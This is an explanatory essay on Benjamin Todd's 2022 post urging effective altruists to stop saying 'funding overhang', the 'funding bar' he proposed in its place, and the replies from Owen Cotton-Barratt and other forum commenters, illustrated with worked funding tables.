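# Benjamin Todd's "Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'" and the replies to it

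## Where the phrase "funding overhang" came from and what it was taken to mean

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good with a given amount of money or work. Its members support global health, farm animal welfare, and what they call longtermist causes, which aim to improve the long-run future, chiefly by reducing risks from advanced AI and pandemics. 80,000 Hours, a charity within the movement, advises people on how to do good with their careers. Much of its advice depends on whether the movement needs people's money or their work more, a question that Benjamin Todd, one of the charity's founders, has written about for years.

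On 10 July 2022 Todd published a short post, *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, on the movement's online forum. People used "funding overhang" to mean that there was more money available than good projects, or people to run them, could absorb. Todd had helped to spread the phrase, but he now asked people to drop it and speak instead of a "bar" for funding that rises and falls.

Effective altruism began with very little money. In *EA and the current funding situation*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2022) recalled that in 2013 the staff of the Centre for Effective Altruism worked in the basement of an estate agent's office. Starting salaries were £15,000, and the centre could pay anyone at first only because MacAskill had lent it his life savings of £7,000. The movement's most distinctive career path in those years was earning to give, which meant taking a well-paid job to donate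 much of the income.

Then very rich donors arrived. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna plan to give away nearly all their fortune within their lifetimes. They became the main funders of Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grantmaker (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025). Sam Bankman-Fried took up earning to give after meeting MacAskill at a student event in 2012, and later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

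### From talent gaps to an overhang

Todd made the first version of his argument in November 2015, in 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps*. He argued that most of the causes the movement supported were shorter of people than of money. He defined a cause as constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than giving the cause that worker's salary in cash.

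He also expected the imbalance to grow over the next two to five years, because he could see more money coming but no comparable increase in labour. Many people earning to give had only just started their careers, and he thought their donations might rise tenfold. Open Philanthropy was granting several tens of millions of dollars a year, but might eventually give as much as $8 billion. At a 5% return, that sum would earn $400 million a year, so the funders would have to spend well over that each year to draw it down. He made exceptions for groups campaigning against factory farming, which had plenty of volunteers and no money to hire them, and for cash transfers to the world's poorest people, which could absorb almost any sum.

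In 2015 Todd wrote about "talent gaps". By November 2020 he was talking about "the overhang argument", in a podcast with his colleague Arden Koehler (Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*). He explained that money and certain kinds of labour complement each other, so the more money there is to give away, the more can be done by a good grantmaker or by someone who can found or manage a large project. When Open Philanthropy began granting on a large scale, around 2016, billions of dollars became available, but the number of people did not grow tenfold to match. Higher pay could only partly close the gap, since a salary cannot make a researcher care deeply about AI safety, for example. Todd guessed in 2020 that the overhang had shrunk since then, because the number of people was growing by about 30% a year and few new billionaires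 had appeared.

### The estimates of July 2021

Eight months later, Todd had changed his mind. In *Is effective altruism growing?*, published by 80,000 Hours in July 2021, he estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes, most of it not yet spent. Moskovitz and Tuna accounted for $22.5 billion of this and the founders of FTX for $16.5 billion, together about 85% of the total. Todd put the 2015 figure at about $10 billion, which implies growth of 37% a year.

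Spending was about $420 million a year, which he called just over 1% of the capital (it is nearer 0.9%). The median leader in a 2020 survey thought 3% would be right. He took the number of people from the movement's own annual survey, which gave about 7,400 active members, growing by 10–20% a year between 2018 and 2020. He warned that all of these figures were "extremely rough" and that the $46 billion could easily be off by $10 billion.

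He illustrated the overhang with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". He assumed that the capital could yield 2% a year forever without shrinking, and calculated the overhang as that income minus the cost of employing 30% of the members at $100,000 each.

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Yearly income at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
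| Members on donors' payroll (30%) | 750 | 2,250 |
| Yearly cost of employing them | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

Capital had grown fivefold, membership threefold, and the difference between income and wages about sixfold. Todd pointed out in a footnote that 2% might be too cautious. If donors meant to use up the capital over thirty years, roughly a member's career, they could withdraw 3–4% a year. At 4%, the 2021 overhang is $1,775 million, more than twice his figure.

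The weak point of the example is the $225 million, a fixed amount of spending that it treats as enough. Every dollar beyond that counts as surplus, whatever it might achieve. Yet by Todd's own estimate, donors were already giving $420 million a year, nearly twice as much. The two figures don't contradict each other, because much of that money went to things like malaria nets, which cost a great deal but need few members of the movement to distribute them. The $775 million therefore measures how much income exceeded one particular wage bill, not whether the movement had run out of good uses for money.

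Todd also compared the stocks of labour and capital instead of their yearly flows. If a member's work is worth between $50,000 and $500,000 a year and the average career has twenty years left, the labour of 7,400 members is worth between $7.4 billion and $74 billion, with a central guess of $20 billion. He concluded that this labour was most likely worth less than the nearly $50 billion of capital, although the top of his range is higher than that. Economists usually suppose that labour is worth more than capital in the economy as a whole.

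### What he inferred for careers

Most readers of 80,000 Hours wanted to know what to do with their careers, and here Todd estimated how much a donor would have to give to be as valuable as one more person doing the work. His estimates covered only longtermist causes and "meta" work, which means building up the movement itself and researching its priorities. He thought an additional donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to be as valuable as one more well-suited grantmaker, founder or research leader. For supporting roles, such as research assistants and operations staff, his range was $400,000 to $4 million a year. He added that all of these figures varied hugely with the person and the circumstances.

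It followed that earning to give was worth less than before, and he urged people early in their careers to seriously consider other options first. He acknowledged that those options were scarce. From a count of advertisements on his charity's job board, he estimated that there were about 240 supporting roles a year for perhaps 1,000 members looking to start in such jobs.

These exchange rates puzzled some readers. A commenter on *Is effective altruism growing?* asked why the charities didn't simply pay more if one more person was worth millions. Todd replied that doubling salaries might enlarge the pool of candidates by only about 10%. In his example, ten staff each cost $100,000 and produce $1 million of value, for a total net gain of $9 million. If the charity doubles everyone's pay to attract an eleventh, it spends $2.2 million to produce $11 million, a net gain of $8.8 million, which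 is $200,000 less than before.

Another commenter doubted that members cared so little about pay, arguing that if this were true, the software engineers and consultants among them would be giving away more than half of their incomes, and few were. Todd granted that the answer depends on how people respond to higher pay. If a 20% raise were enough to bring in the eleventh worker, the net gain would increase to about $9.7 million, but he did not expect his own charity to see such a response. The claim that people were worth so much more than money therefore depends heavily on a guess about how little labour money can buy, which Todd supported mainly with his experience of hiring.

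### Three ways of hearing the phrase

People took "funding overhang" in at least three ways. Some thought it meant that extra money was useless, some that grants were easy to get, and some that another capable person would do more good than another large donation. Todd argued only the last of these in July 2021.

The title of a reply to Todd's 2022 post, Cotton-Barratt's *What I mean by "funding overhang" (and why it doesn't mean money isn't helpful)* (2022), shows that some people took the phrase in its bleakest sense, that money isn't helpful. Todd's example, which counts $775 million a year as surplus, does invite that reading, but he had written beside it that the money was not wasted. Donors could invest it and spend it later, or use it to employ people outside the movement, such as academics. The loss to the movement would be a set of especially good opportunities that only people who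 shared its outlook could take. He also listed useful things that someone earning to give could still do, such as backing small projects that Open Philanthropy had no time to assess.

He also said the overhang was "less obvious" in global health. When pressed in the comments, he explained that it depended on how cost-effective a programme had to be. There was a big overhang for anything more cost-effective than the charities then recommended by GiveWell, the movement's main charity evaluator, because funders would gladly pay for much more of it if it existed. For programmes about as good as those charities, money and opportunities were fairly well balanced. For donors willing to accept something ten to twenty times less cost-effective, cash transfers could ultimately absorb billions. Global health could therefore be said to have an overhang, a balance or a shortage of money, depending on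 the standard used.

Todd's writing gives even less support to the idea that grants were easy to get. He did say that one extra grantmaker or founder could "unlock millions of dollars" that would otherwise stay invested, which may have given applicants that impression. But he warned in the same post that these roles require deep knowledge of the movement and a great deal of trust from its members. MacAskill reported in May 2022 that the Future Fund, the new foundation backed by FTX money, had rejected over 95% of the applications in its open call even though it was trying to scale up its giving rapidly.

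Todd had noticed the misunderstanding by October 2021, three months after the post. He told a conference in London that talk of a funding overhang "makes it sound like it's easy to get funding", just as his earlier talk of talent constraints had made it sound easy to get a job. He said neither was true. In his introduction to the talk, which 80,000 Hours published as *The growth of effective altruism*, he called his use of the phrase "probably a mistake". But he stood by the underlying claim, and repeated in the talk that he would often prefer one well-suited person to millions of dollars a year. He says he stopped using the phrase around this time, but other people kept using it into the following year.

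### The market fall of 2022

In the July 2021 post, Todd expected the overhang to last at least five more years, but technology stocks and cryptocurrencies crashed within that time. He had written in the same post that such a crash was fairly likely in the short term and could move the balance somewhat back towards people.

On 5 July 2022, in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, Berger and Favaloro (2022) announced on behalf of Open Philanthropy that its available assets had fallen by about 40% since the end of 2021. They attributed the fall entirely to the stock market and said the main donors still intended to give away virtually everything. Open Philanthropy would now allocate $350 million to GiveWell's recommended charities that year, down from the tentatively planned $500 million. GiveWell (2022) announced the same day that six months earlier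 it had held more money than it could spend on programmes that met its standard, but that it now had less than it could spend on them.

The figures only partly support the impression many people had that the overhang had gone. GiveWell's position had reversed partly because of the market and partly because its researchers had found up to $750 million worth of programmes at least six times as cost-effective as cash transfers, more than the $500 million to $600 million it expected to receive. Open Philanthropy's $350 million was up from $300 million the year before, and across all causes the organisation recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*.

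Nor had the movement's wealth shrunk much on paper. When Ugarte, in *Dissecting EA's Balance Sheet*, repeated Todd's estimate in mid-2022 with the same method, the total came to $43 billion, because gains at FTX had made up for most of Moskovitz's losses. (Those gains vanished with FTX itself that November.)

Even if all of the movement's capital had fallen by 40%, not just Open Philanthropy's share, Todd's example would still give an overhang of $375 million a year, using $30 billion instead of $50 billion. That is three times his figure for 2015. The surplus that had disappeared by July 2022 was GiveWell's, measured against its own standard of cost-effectiveness, and Todd's calculation doesn't include such a standard.

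## Todd's argument for speaking of a bar instead

Todd wanted people to talk about a funding bar instead of a funding overhang. He had already spoken of funding bars in his October 2021 talk. On 8 July 2022, three days after GiveWell announced its shortage, he returned to the idea in a comment on the forum's copy of the announcement. Sebastian Schwiecker had commented that the movement should invest heavily in fundraising "instead of worrying about a perceived funding overhang". Todd replied that people shouldn't think in terms of overhangs, because there is only "a marginal funding bar" that goes up and down. Two days later he explained the idea in *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*.

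### Ranking everything and funding from the top

Todd objects to "overhang" because it suggests there is a correct amount of money, so that a movement can have too little or too much. He sees the same problem in "funding gap", and in "funding constrained" when people use it as a yes-or-no label. He thinks more money always helps, but each addition helps less than the one before because donors can pay for the best projects first.

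If no amount is correct, donors need some other way to decide what to pay for. Todd hopes that effective altruism will exist for many decades, and he asks how much the movement should give each year to do the most good over that period. Ideally, its members would rank every opportunity they will face in those decades by cost-effectiveness, then fund or work on the best ones first until they had used up all their resources. The bar is the cost-effectiveness of the last grant or job they reach. The opportunities that deserve support are those more cost-effective than the bar.

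Suppose, for example, that there are five possible projects, and donors can pay for part of a project if they can't afford all of it. The units of good are arbitrary.

| Project | Cost | Good per dollar | Spending from a $25 million pot | Spending from a $50 million pot | Spending from an $80 million pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 million | 20 | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
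| B | $20 million | 12 | $15 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| C | $30 million | 8 | – | $20 million | $30 million |
| D | $40 million | 5 | – | – | $20 million |
| E | $100 million | 2 | – | – | – |
| **The bar** | | | **12** | **8** | **5** |
| **Total good** | | | **380 million** | **600 million** | **780 million** |

With $50 million, donors can pay for all of A and B and two-thirds of C, so the bar is 8. With $80 million, they can also pay for the rest of C and half of D, and the bar falls to 5. With $25 million, they can't fully fund B, and the bar rises to 12.

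The bar is also the marginal value of money, meaning the good that one more dollar would do given what donors already spend. With $50 million available, an extra dollar would go to C and do 8 units of good, and losing a dollar would reduce the good done through C by the same amount. (If the money runs out exactly at the end of a project, the last dollar did more good than the next one would, but on a list of thousands of small projects the difference would be tiny.) The average dollar does 12 units of good, but that figure isn't relevant to someone deciding whether to donate, because A and B are already funded.

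Nobody in the example has more money than they can use. Increasing funding by 60%, from $50 million to $80 million, produces only 30% more good, but the extra $30 million still produces 180 million units of good. Todd thinks additional funding has been useful in this sense all along, and that only its value has changed.

### What moves the bar

The level of the bar depends on how many resources the movement has and how many opportunities it discovers. Todd names four things that can change from year to year: the number of new donors, stock market returns, the discovery of new opportunities, and world events that create or remove opportunities.

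New donors and good returns lower the bar, as in the example, while discovering better projects raises it. Suppose donors with $50 million learn of a sixth project, which costs $25 million and does 15 units of good per dollar. They would now fund A, then the new project and three-quarters of B, but none of C. The bar rises from 8 to 12 even though nobody has lost any money, and the total good rises from 600 million to 755 million units. This is part of what happened to GiveWell in 2022. A rising bar can therefore be good news, which is hard to express with only the word "shortage".

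Todd says the bar moves only when *expectations* about these four things change. The pot includes money that the movement won't receive for years, so a donation that everyone expected has already lowered the bar by the time it arrives.

Five days before Todd's post, Berger and Favaloro had described nearly the same procedure for Open Philanthropy, with a list covering fifty years of possible grants. They also discounted the cost of future grants, because a dollar set aside now earns a return and can pay for more than a dollar's worth of grants next year. They admitted that nobody could write such a list. From a rough simulation, they concluded that each year Open Philanthropy should spend about 8–10% of the remaining assets it meant for programmes like GiveWell's.

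So billions of unspent dollars don't by themselves show that a movement has too much money. Funders are holding some of the money for better projects later. GiveWell (2021) gave this reason for its plan to carry over about $110 million into 2022. Its staff could have given all of it to cash transfers, but they expected to find programmes several times as cost-effective within a few years.

Real funders also have to decide on some grants before they have seen the others, so in practice they base the bar on a forecast. In July 2022, a reader of GiveWell's blog asked why the organisation was raising its bar. Miranda Kaplan, a GiveWell staff member, replied that if it kept funding weaker programmes all year, it might have no money left for better ones by December. She said GiveWell had tried to set the bar so that it would spend roughly as much as it took in, and conceded that the exact level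 had been "somewhat arbitrary".

### A bar for money and a bar for work

Todd's definition covers jobs as well as grants, and the two can have different bars. The bar for direct work is the value of the last job that is still worth someone's time. He writes that if the bar for funding falls and the bar for direct work stays the same, earning to give becomes less attractive by comparison, and one could say the movement has become less funding constrained.

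Suppose a software engineer could either donate $100,000 a year or leave for a charity job that is right at the bar for direct work and produces 600,000 units of good a year after its costs. When the bar for funding is 8 units of good per dollar, the donation does 800,000 units of good, so the engineer should keep earning. When the bar falls to 5, the donation does only 500,000, so the job is the better choice, even though the donation is still worth making and neither the engineer nor the job has changed.

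Speaking of a bar lets Todd restate his July 2021 argument without mentioning a surplus. New money had lowered the bar for funding, he says, while good grantmakers and founders remained as scarce as before, so people who could do those jobs should think harder about switching to them. He says founders of new charities should also aim to be more cost-effective than the current bar, because the further they exceed it, the more easily they will raise money.

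### The figures, and how they compare with GiveWell's

Todd thought the bar was easiest to measure for GiveWell's recommended charities. He put the marginal charity at roughly 10 times as cost-effective as cash transfers around 2015, 7 times in 2021 and 8 times in 2022. He guessed that the bar for longtermist causes had moved more, from "maybe" 10 units in 2015 down to 2, then back up to 3 when he wrote. He concluded that the overall bar was still lower than before 2019, but not as low as it had seemed six months earlier.

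In an update published five days before Todd's post, GiveWell wrote that its bar had been around 6 times cash at the start of 2022 and that it now expected to raise the bar to 10. GiveWell (2023) later confirmed that it had done so. Todd was right that the bar had fallen and then risen, but the rise was about 14% by his figures and about 67% by GiveWell's.

His figures are much closer to Open Philanthropy's. In *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, Berger (2021) reported that Open Philanthropy was lowering its bar for GiveWell's recommendations by about 20%, which would take 10 down to 8. In July 2022 Berger and Favaloro guessed that GiveWell's marginal recommendation would be about 20% more impactful than the year before, which would take Todd's 7 up to 8.4. Todd may not have made a mistake, because a funder's threshold is not quite the same as the quality of the last programme it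 funds. But if GiveWell's threshold is the right measure, the bar in global health had already returned to Todd's 2015 figure when he wrote that the bar was still lower than before 2019.

Todd's own figures for 2021 also differ. In his October 2021 talk, published by 80,000 Hours, he put the bar in global development around the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets, at 15 times cash. That is about double the 7 he later gave for the same year, and the difference is larger than either of the changes he described in global health.

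The longtermist figures are harder to assess because Todd doesn't define their unit, and they can't be compared with the multiples of cash. His ideal procedure would use a single list and a single bar for all causes. The reason, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), is that donors can do more good with the same money by moving some of it from grants with a lower bar to grants with a higher one. To do this across causes, though, donors would have to agree on how many bed nets a given reduction in the risk of a future catastrophe is worth, and many don't.

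### When a change in the bar matters

Todd thought that most changes in the bar should not affect what people do. He wrote that the uncertainties in effective altruism are so large that a change by a factor of 2 won't change many decisions, though a change by a factor of 5 or 10 is much more likely to do so.

The software engineer seems to be a counterexample because the example treats the value of the charity job as known, so a fall from 8 to 5, a factor of only 1.6, was enough to reverse the decision. If the job could be producing anything from 200,000 to 2 million units of good, it hardly matters whether the donation does 800,000 or 500,000, and the engineer would do better to find out more about the job. Todd's estimates of people's value in supporting roles had the same tenfold range.

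By this rule, none of the changes at GiveWell should have altered many decisions. The fall from 10 to 7 is a factor of 1.4, the rise from 7 to 8 is a factor of 1.1, and even GiveWell's own increase from 6 to 10 is less than a factor of 2. The longtermist bar's recovery from 2 to 3 is also too small, so Todd did not expect the market fall to change much.

That leaves the longtermist bar's fall from 10 to 2 between 2015 and 2021, a factor of 5. Todd says it was important to flag the change over those years, and it is the only one of his figures large enough to justify telling people to reconsider their careers. It is also his least supported figure, since he offers no data for it. A fall is plausible given how much new money had arrived, but the career advice depends on how large the fall was. If the bar had fallen to 4 instead of 2, the change would have been a factor of 2.5, much nearer the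 size that he thinks rarely matters.

The rule also works less well for large funders than for individuals. Berger and Favaloro compare a charity that distributes bed nets with one that researches new malaria treatments. In Open Philanthropy's units, which are different from GiveWell's, the first $10 million for bed nets might score 1,100 and the next $10 million 1,000, because the charity can move on to another region. The first $10 million for research might score 2,000 and the next only 500, because there aren't enough specialists to hire. If the bar rises by 11%, from 950 to 1,050, the bed net charity loses $10 million, half its money, and the research charity loses nothing.

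A similar but larger change came the following year, when Open Philanthropy raised its bar for global health and wellbeing from 1,100–1,200 to slightly over 2,000, still less than a factor of 2. It also reduced its support for GiveWell's recommendations from $350 million to $100 million a year. A funder with many grants close to the bar can't ignore such changes, though a person choosing a career probably can.

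### Can the list run out?

Todd's argument assumes that there is always something further down the list to fund. Matt Boyd questioned this in the comments on *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, drawing on how health systems set priorities. New Zealand's Pharmaceutical Management Agency, for example, works out what each medicine costs per quality-adjusted life year (a year of life in full health, or its equivalent). It then ranks the medicines and spends its budget from the top down until the money runs out, as Todd recommends. Boyd argued that there is a funding constraint if treatments worth having remain unfunded, and an overhang if the agency has paid for everything and still has money left.

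Todd asked what makes a treatment "worth" having. He said one can always find ways to improve health further, but they become less and less cost-effective. Boyd agreed that, for this reason, health systems basically never have an overhang, and he expected the same to be true of effective altruism. But he pointed out that some worthwhile projects might not be on anyone's list yet.

Todd then went further and denied that there could ever be an overhang in Boyd's sense. Suppose all the worthwhile projects produce 10 units of good per dollar. Once donors have funded those, they can fund everything that produces at least 1 unit, then at least 0.1, then 0.01, and so on forever. Any line between worthwhile and not worthwhile is therefore arbitrary.

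Boyd accepted this in theory but answered that, in practice, the list contains only the few projects someone has formally assessed, and nobody knows how worthwhile most others are. Once donors have funded everything on the list, it would make sense for them to pay for more assessments to expand it.

Todd's reply shows that "more money than good projects" has no meaning until someone says how good a project must be, but not that a funder can always spend more money well this year. GiveWell had illustrated the difficulty in 2021 with three imaginary opportunities: $5 million for malaria medication in Chad and $5 million for it in Burkina Faso, both 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers, and $20 million for cash transfers in Nigeria. A funder with $15 million and a bar of 8 times cash can spend $10 million. Cash transfers are the next step down on Todd's ladder, but a funder who expects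 to find more programmes at 8 times cash should keep the remaining $5 million unspent until researchers find them.

GiveWell itself was in this position in 2021, when it expected to have $560 million available and to identify $450 million worth of programmes. It said the biggest obstacle to finding more at its current bar was a shortage of researchers, not of good opportunities. This supports Boyd's description of how money comes to be left over. But his remedy fits Todd's scheme quite well, because donors can pay for assessments too, and can rank them on the list by how much good they are likely to do. GiveWell was already expanding its research team, from seventeen people in 2019 to twenty-two in 2021. The ranked list leaves out how long such work takes. A donor can decide in a day to fund more research, but the programmes it leads to may not be ready for years.

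### What Todd would still call an overhang

Todd suggested that "overhang" could sensibly describe either a sudden increase in funding that has lowered the bar or a time when skills that complement spending, such as grantmaking, have become much more valuable. By his account, the movement had been through both by 2021. He still preferred to avoid the word because he thought people who use it could too easily slip back into thinking in black and white.

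## Cotton-Barratt's case for keeping the concept

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in Oxford, thought one thing about the movement's money was close to black and white. Within two hours of Todd's post, he commented that "funding overhang" had some helpful connotations Todd had left out, and shortly before midnight he published a post explaining what he meant by the phrase. He wasn't sure people should keep using it, but he wanted them to keep the idea, and he didn't think talk of a bar could replace it.

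### Two flows

Cotton-Barratt pictures a flow of people ready to do projects and a flow of money from donors ready to pay for them. Funders and workers have to find each other for work to happen. What one more person or dollar achieves depends on which flow is larger.

| | One more capable person | One more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| **Labour overhang** (many more qualified people than donors can pay) | Improves the quality of the work, but hardly changes how many people have jobs | Helps to employ more people |
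| **Rough balance** | Replaces someone less talented, or pushes wages down so that the same money buys more work | Helps to pay a reasonable candidate who would have missed out, or to attract someone new |
| **Funding overhang** (much more money than people can use) | Adds to the number of people working, because funders can pay for them without dropping anyone else | Mostly stays in savings or goes to another area, though it may raise salaries a little |

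Cotton-Barratt thinks many academic fields have a labour overhang, with fierce competition for PhD places and then for professorships. Extra money in such a field increases the number of researchers more than it increases their total output, because the best candidates would have found jobs anyway.

Cotton-Barratt thought direct work in longtermist causes had a funding overhang. He thought it had existed for about three years, though not ten years earlier, and would probably not last forever. Todd began his post by saying that the overhang "seems to have gone away", but Cotton-Barratt didn't think it had in these causes, even after the market fall.

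In the comments on Cotton-Barratt's post, Max Clarke objected that the model leaves out people's quality. He argued that organisations hire only people above some "quality line", so more applicants below it change nothing. Cotton-Barratt agreed, but said that where a person falls relative to the line depends heavily on how much context they have and whether they find the right role. Cotton-Barratt didn't think any of this changed the concept.

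The size of an overhang depends on the standard applied, as Todd said in his answer to Boyd about worthwhile projects. If a charity lowers its hiring bar, it can employ more people immediately, and the overhang shrinks even though no new candidates have appeared. Cotton-Barratt may have been about to make a similar point, because he writes in his post that the scale of the overhang "isn't absolute; there are", and the sentence breaks off there.

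### What the phrase conveys

"Funding overhang" brought three things to Cotton-Barratt's mind, and he thought all of them were true of longtermist work in July 2022.

One is that spending is out of equilibrium, so donors are giving away less than they would if they could find enough to fund. Todd himself had already written in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021) that giving away about 1% of the capital a year seemed too low even for patient donors. He thought the main reason was that money had arrived faster than the movement could build up its grantmaking and research. Someone who knows only that the bar is at 3 units can't tell whether donors are saving by choice or because they have nobody to fund.

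Another is that the amount of work barely responds to funding, which economists call a low elasticity. If 10% more money produced 10% more work, the elasticity would be 1. In Todd's example of a charity that doubles everyone's pay to attract an eleventh worker, 120% more spending produces 10% more work, so the elasticity is about 0.08.

The phrase also suggested to him that labour has a higher discount rate than money, meaning that a worker loses more value by arriving a year late than a donation does. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism in 2018?* (2018), a survey of leaders of the movement's organisations, provides some evidence for this. The leaders said how large a donation in three years would have to be to match $100,000 now, and the median answer implies a discount rate of 16% a year. They also said how late two good hires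 could arrive and still be worth as much as one good hire now. The median answer was two years, which implies a rate of 41% a year.

By these medians, a two-year delay halves the value of a hire but reduces the value of a donation by only a quarter. If a good hire was worth a $1 million donation at the time of the survey, an equally good hire two years later would be worth a donation of about $670,000 made then. The leaders seem to have expected the shortage of people to ease. But 80,000 Hours had very little confidence in the figures, partly because some leaders said they had no use for a second person with the same skills, which wasn't what the question was about.

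Cotton-Barratt thought perhaps the most important thing "funding overhang" conveyed was that someone with a great idea and the people to carry it out can probably get money, and that taking it won't deprive other projects already under way. This is narrower than "funding is easy to get", since most applicants don't have both the idea and the people.

### The search for better words

Todd replied the next morning. He agreed that the phrase referred to something real, but he preferred to say that the movement was "becoming less funding constrained", because that sounds more like a continuum. He thought "less funding constrained and more constrained by X" was better still. He then edited *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'* to recommend talking about being more or less funding constrained, as well as about the bar. 80,000 Hours had already reached a similar view about "talent gaps". In April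 2019 it added a note to its 2018 survey advising people to name the specific skills a problem lacks instead of talking about talent in general.

Todd edited the post again a week later. In the most upvoted comment in the thread, Vaidehi Agarwalla pointed out that he hadn't mentioned his own widely read 2021 post. Agarwalla also said 80,000 Hours had a pattern of popularising an idea, such as earning to give or management consulting, and later telling people they had taken it too far. Todd added a link to the 2021 post and agreed that there was some truth in this, but he didn't think anyone had chosen the wrong career because of "funding overhang".

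Marcel D, another commenter, thought people should choose words that fit the point they want to make, so someone who thinks the movement needs more talent should talk about talent. Marcel D found "funding overhang" simpler when money is plentiful compared with several things at once, such as people, ideas and connections, and the question is how money could help supply them. Marcel D had never thought the term was a big deal.

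A commenter, brb243, replied that people shouldn't describe the situation differently to different audiences, announcing a funding overhang when they want workers and a talent overhang when they want donations. To brb243, "funding overhang" meant that the movement had to change how it spent its money, which was useful for donors to hear too.

Cotton-Barratt saw a different problem with Todd's new wording. He thought some key work was "barely funding constrained at all" and didn't mind if people rounded this off to "not funding constrained". But he worried that listeners would be quicker to conclude that extra money isn't helpful than if they had heard "funding overhang".

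### Two values of money

To prevent that mistake, Cotton-Barratt distinguished the value of spending more now to get more work done now from the overall value of money. He thought spending more now on some longtermist work had so little value that people could treat it as zero, but he was "definitely not OK" with their treating the overall value of money that way.

The overall value can be high because donors save what they can't use. Cotton-Barratt expected the overhang to end eventually, and the savings to then pay for work that would otherwise not happen. It could end while large sums remained unspent, since the people in charge of them would still have to choose between this year's projects and later ones. Even a donation to a fully funded charity does some good, because another donor can then give that charity less and save the difference. A donor with local knowledge may do better by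 finding a project that nobody else would have funded.

But saving is risky too. More than a third of the money in Todd's 2021 estimate belonged to the founders of FTX, which collapsed four months after Cotton-Barratt wrote.

He also offered a "very rough figure" for the overall value of money: 100 nanodooms averted per $1 million. The forum post *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million probability of an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A nanodoom is one in a billion, so 100 nanodooms is one in ten million. At this rate, $1 billion would reduce the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.99%.

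If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive today, reducing its probability by one in ten million saves 800 lives on average, at $1,250 each. In his 2021 article on small donors, Todd cited an estimate that giving $4,250 to a charity 8 times as cost-effective as cash transfers does as much good as saving a young child's life. By this crude comparison, even without counting future generations, a dollar that longtermist donors had no immediate use for was still worth over three times as much as a dollar given to such a charity.

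Other people's guesses varied widely. In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off* (2021), a forum question, the asker was comfortable paying about $100 million for a reduction of 0.01 percentage points, but leaned against paying $1 billion. One respondent suggested $1 billion, and probably more at the margin, because the movement seemed to have plenty of money and was more constrained in other ways. Another derived $20 billion from an interview with Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, who had meant her estimate of what money could achieve to be conservative. Cotton-Barratt's figure falls within this range, but the highest guess is 200 times the lowest.

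He meant the figure to apply only to money that isn't closely correlated with the movement's other future funding. A donor whose wealth is in the same technology stocks as Moskovitz's will have the most to give when the movement is already rich and the bar for funding is low, so the money will do less good.

### A ranked list over two years

Todd's ranked list can show both values of money if it includes a limit on how many projects people can run each year. Suppose there is $80 million for projects A to D from the earlier example, but only enough people to run A and B this year. The teams for C and D are still training and can start next year. For simplicity, savings earn no interest.

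| Project | Good per dollar | When people can run it | Spending from an $80 million pot | Spending from an $81 million pot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | This year | $10 million | $10 million |
| B | 12 | This year | $20 million | $20 million |
| C | 8 | Next year | $30 million | $30 million |
| D | 5 | Next year | $20 million | $21 million |
| **Spent this year** | | | **$30 million** | **$30 million** |
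| **Total good** | | | **780 million** | **785 million** |

The extra $1 million funds nothing new this year, but next year it pays for more of D and does 5 million units of good. Todd is right that more money is still useful, and the bar is still at 5, as it was when people could run every project at once. Cotton-Barratt is also right, because donors have $50 million that nobody can use yet, and adding to it gets no more work done this year.

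More people would make a difference immediately. Suppose another team appears this year with a $10 million project that does 12 units of good per dollar. Donors would pay for it by spending $10 million less on D, and the total good would rise by 70 million units. Without the new team, donors would need to spend another $14 million on D to do that much extra good.

Spending more now can also be worth more than money is worth overall. Suppose A and B have to start this year, but donors have only $20 million now and will get the other $60 million next year. They can pay for only half of B, so another dollar this year would do 12 units of good, while a dollar next year would do 5. Cotton-Barratt remarks that borrowing to give would be a good strategy here. If the donors borrowed $10 million to finish B and spent that much less on D, they would gain 70 million units, minus whatever the interest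 cost them.

The bar is more useful than the word "overhang" for deciding what to turn down, as in GiveWell's example of the malaria programmes. Suppose project E, which does only 2 units of good per dollar, could start this year. Every dollar spent on E would leave a dollar less for D next year, a loss of 3 units, even though funding E would look free while the $50 million sits in the bank.

In November 2021, Open Philanthropy committed most of the money to buy a historic house near Oxford as a venue for workshops and conferences. Cotton-Barratt had chosen the venue, and he and his wife contributed a small part of the cost. In a comment on *Why did CEA buy Wytham Abbey?*, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy recalled that work on existential risk had seemed to have "a funding overhang", so Zabel's team was looking for more ways to spend money and was experimenting with saying yes by default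 to projects that were ready to go. The team estimated the real cost in the low millions, since the charity that bought the house could resell it. After the "huge decline in available funds" that followed, Zabel didn't know whether the team would make the same grant again. The purchase may still have been worthwhile, but it left the funders with less money for the period when funds were scarcer.

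### A matter of degree or two states

Todd and Cotton-Barratt still disagreed about whether being short of money is only a matter of degree. Cotton-Barratt saw "something binary" in whether a lack of funding was holding back more good work at that moment, though he acknowledged a "decent size grey area in the middle". He thought longtermist work had stayed firmly at one end even as the funding bar moved.

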